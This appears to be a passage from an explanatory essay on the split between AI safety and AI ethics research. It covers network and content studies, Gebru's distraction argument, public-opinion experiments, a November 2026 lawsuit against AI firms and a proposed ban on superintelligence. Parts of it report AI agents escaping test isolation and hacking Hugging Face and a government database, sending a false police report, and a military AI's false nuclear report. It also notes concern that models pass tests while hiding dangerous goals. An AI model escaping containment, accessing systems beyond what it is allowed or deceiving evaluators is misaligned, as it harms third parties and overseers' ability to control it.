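However, this calculation allows only two groups, and 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller apparently left these authors out or assigned each to one side, so the 83.1% figure may exclude much of the contact between the camps. But some of these authors may never have worked on both subjects, because the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation".

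Roytburg and Miller also write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. Their detailed results, however, are about authors and the chains of co-authors that link them. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who have never worked together may still be linked through a shared co-author, or through a longer chain. The best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. This concentration arises because a few prolific people connect the whole network, and it has very little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

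The table shows what percentage of pairs of researchers have a chain of a given length between them.

| Maximum steps in the chain | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

The two communities are clearly divided within three steps. Within five steps, though, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Some separation remains, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But ethics researchers also have relatively few connections to one another.

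"Safety" is a broad category in this study. Someone who studies how image classifiers cope with unusual photographs counts as a safety researcher, whatever they think about extinction. Researchers who worry about extinction often publish on forums, as preprints or in lab reports, and the study includes none of these. It therefore misses some collaborations, such as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and whose many co-authors include Emma Strubell, lead author of the 2019 energy study. It also drops the 78% of authors who had only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

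People can also influence each other without writing papers together, as when OpenAI adopted the model cards that Mitchell and Gebru had proposed at Google. Roytburg and Miller compared their network only with randomised versions of itself. Computer vision and machine translation researchers might be just as separate without there being a schism between them.

### What each community studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the content of 3,550 papers. Their 1,770 ethics papers are everything FAccT and AIES had published since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the publications of some individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI. One author then read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper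 up to three risk categories.

Ethics papers were mostly about discrimination, especially biased automated decisions and the lack of good measures of fairness. Safety papers most often dealt with flaws in how people design and test systems, such as unreliable benchmarks or models that fit their training data too closely. Weapons and political destabilisation also came up, but most safety papers were about other things. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, while safety researchers almost never do. Ethics researchers had not taken up the safety researchers' practice of monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

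Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both communities study, usually with different questions in mind. Two are misuse and badly specified systems, and the other five are in the table.

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers ask | What safety researchers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Can people understand a decision and challenge it? | Can developers understand and control the model? |
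| Poor benchmarks | Do they measure fair outcomes? | Do they measure robustness and dangerous abilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undocumented data | Where did the data come from, and is it abusive or copyrighted? | How does the data affect what a model memorises and can do? |
| Changing conditions | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |

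Abstracts in the two fields have also grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent convergence may come from researchers using the same AI writing tools.

These results are compatible with those of Roytburg and Miller, because people can work on similar problems without working together. They may then waste effort rediscovering each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the tension between the camps. In "radical confrontation", people try to discredit the other side, for instance by calling ethics research non-technical or attributing bad motives to the founders of AI safety. In "disengagement", they avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they share a conference or project but divide the work, so that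 one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. The EU's AI Act similarly sets separate legal duties for each camp's concerns.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer "critical bridging", in which people argue openly about their differences while working on problems they share. Hofmann and colleagues' study of dialect prejudice suggests one such problem, which is how to detect faults that training hides. In that study, human feedback made GPT-3.5 speak well of African Americans but left its prejudice against their dialect in place. Existential-safety researchers fear that training could likewise teach a model to behave well in tests without removing a dangerous goal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept, though, that confrontation may be better when a compromise would only produce weak rules.

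### Gebru's argument about distraction

Neither study measured whether one community takes attention or money from the other. Timnit Gebru argued that this is happening in several interviews in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. She also thinks that talk of extinction helps the companies sell their products and avoid responsibility for them.

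The leaders of the AI companies say that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but also that it could cure diseases and solve climate change. Both claims present the product as immensely powerful. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview by Duran (2026), Gebru described the "coded message" as a promise of utopia if the good guys control the machine and a threat of apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the warnings with OpenAI and Anthropic's planned stock-market listings and the defence contracts they wanted. Serazio (2026) also argued that such warnings can serve as advertising, in a Fortune commentary titled *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

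Gebru explained the point about blame most fully to The Paper, a Chinese news site, in *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). Her example was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In her account, OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security flaws and tested them without isolating them properly, and the models did what they had been trained to do. She sees this as a company neglecting basic security, but the public heard that a super-powerful AI had escaped and discussed the machine instead of the people who had left it connected to the internet.

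Gebru thinks the same story shapes regulation. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

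In her interview with The Paper, Gebru also argued that exaggerating what AI can do is dangerous in itself. The interviewer described a recent case in which an American military AI system reported that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. The military was preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that the report was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru blamed belief in a "machine god", which she said leads people to trust unreliable software with decisions that could start a war. Meanwhile, she said, the public hears too little about the water and energy that data centres use, the writers and artists whose work companies took without permission, and the effects of chatbots on children.

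### Replies to the argument

Companies' warnings that AI might kill everyone are mostly about future models, so customers can be impressed by a company's progress without fearing the chatbot they already use. This weakens the common reply that no sensible company would advertise its product by saying that it might kill everyone.

A better reply is that many people who give the warnings have nothing to sell. Bostrom and Yudkowsky set out the argument long before companies were marketing chatbots, and Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares in Anthropic when he resigned. Gebru answers that billionaires such as Elon Musk have promoted the idea since 2012, and that belief in it inside the companies resembles a secular religion. But if employees sincerely believe it, marketing can't be the whole explanation. Her argument then has to rest on the effects of the warnings, whatever the motives behind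 them. That argument doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, because a company can profit from saying something true.

The point about blame is stronger, but it doesn't require anyone to play down the danger. A zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open is negligent because tigers are dangerous. Existential-safety researchers have also criticised the companies over these incidents, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for them. A company avoids blame only if it persuades people that nobody could have prevented the accident. Gebru is right to object to that claim, and anyone who thinks the model was dangerous could object to it too.

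Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into its premises and questioned the causal links between them. For example, investment in AI and talk of extinction rose at about the same time, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. They also point out that companies do show concern about present harms, at least those that damage their brands. They agree with Gebru that executives can distract from current harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead. Talk that is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down the present can also distract from those harms.

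Gebru also doubts that the people who check the companies' warnings are independent. She told The Paper that METR gets its money from effective altruists, whose movement is closely tied to existential-safety research, and that one of them, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. She would rather have experienced cybersecurity specialists inspect the companies. METR has shown that it can be critical in its reviews of Anthropic's risk report. But those reviews assessed catastrophic risks, so even strong criticism in them doesn't help someone with a complaint about bias or copyright.

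Safety researchers, in turn, complain that the ethics community's calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague for an engineer to act on. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument." It is a fair criticism of some work, but not of datasheets, error rates for each group or the dialect test, all of which a developer could adopt now.

### Experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how concerned people were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no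 less worried about immediate harms, which remained the much greater concern.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction must mean less concern about bias. It doesn't show what happens after years of such headlines or test Gebru's claim about blame. An experimenter could test that claim by describing the Hugging Face break-in to some people as an escape by a powerful AI and to others as a failure to isolate a test, then asking both groups how much OpenAI should pay.

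The experiments also did not test institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, cites the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Even if individuals can worry about both kinds of risk, foundations have limited money to divide between them, and legislative committees have limited time for hearings.

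To test whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms, researchers need to know whether total attention to AI grew. Suppose a committee holds 10 hearings on AI in a year, 8 of them about present harms. The next year, alarm about extinction leads it to hold 20, 9 of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 45%, but the number has risen by one. If the committee had still held only 10 hearings and given 6 of them to extinction, the number about present harms would have fallen from 8 to 4. Researchers could compare grants, job advertisements and hearings before and after a sudden rise in attention, such as the one that followed the open letter of March 2023.

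The evidence from company documents and laws is suggestive at best. System cards shifted from reporting results by demographic group to reporting dangerous abilities, and discrimination is not among the four risks that the EU's code of practice always covers. Both facts are consistent with existential safety drawing attention away from ethics. But models also became more dangerous during those years, and the AI Act, which the code supports, also regulates AI used in hiring and credit scoring.

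### The lawsuit of November 2026

Even if warnings of extinction protect AI companies from blame, they can also be used against those companies in court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

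The plaintiffs are advocacy groups rather than researchers from either camp. One is Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that has also published on the environmental damage from competition in AI. Its press release announcing the suit, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline. Another plaintiff, the Heat Initiative, campaigns for children's safety online.

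*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a list of incidents. It alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped and hacked another company, and that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. It then quotes the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "great companies" would emerge in the meantime. Gebru could use Altman's remark as evidence that fear of AI and enthusiasm for the business go together.

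The plaintiffs, however, take the warnings literally and write that the companies "are not wrong". They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

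The suit offers something to both communities. Existential-safety researchers would get the halt that many of them want, and a judge might force the companies to defend their safety plans. Ethics researchers would see an existing law used against the companies, as Gebru has asked, and the halt would also stop the companies from using more energy and data to train new models. The plaintiffs also start with specific incidents, the kind of evidence that ethics researchers trust most.

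The suit weakens the claim that talk of extinction mainly helps companies avoid blame, because the plaintiffs are using it to argue that the companies are at fault. If a judge dismisses the case, though, the warnings will have done the companies little harm. If the case succeeds, executives may become more careful about admitting risks in public. That would hurt existential-safety researchers, who depend on the companies' candour for much of what they know about unreleased models.

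### The proposed ban and the remaining disagreement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than people at almost everything. This appeals to existential-safety researchers because a law could bind all American developers at once, whereas a company that stopped voluntarily could see its rivals continue. Its value to ethics researchers would depend on how the law defined superintelligence. If it limited the size of training runs, it would also reduce energy use and the demand for data. If it instead banned a level of ability that Gebru doesn't believe anyone is close to reaching, she would see it as prohibiting almost nothing while confirming the companies' account of what they are building.

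Neither a ban on superintelligence nor a freeze on new models would do much for people whom existing systems treat unfairly. The lawsuit also names only five companies and their affiliates, so developers such as Amazon and China's Moonshot AI could keep training and publishing large open models.

The two communities would also disagree about what should follow a halt. Gebru told The Paper that she supports taking time to test systems thoroughly but distrusts the phrase "slowing AI down", because it implies that there is only one road and the only choice is how fast to travel. She wants small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. Bengio hopes to build advanced AI that is safe by design, and many existential-safety researchers would let training resume once someone showed that the next model would stay under control. That wouldn't satisfy Gebru if the model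 still needed as much electricity as a city and was trained on text taken without permission.
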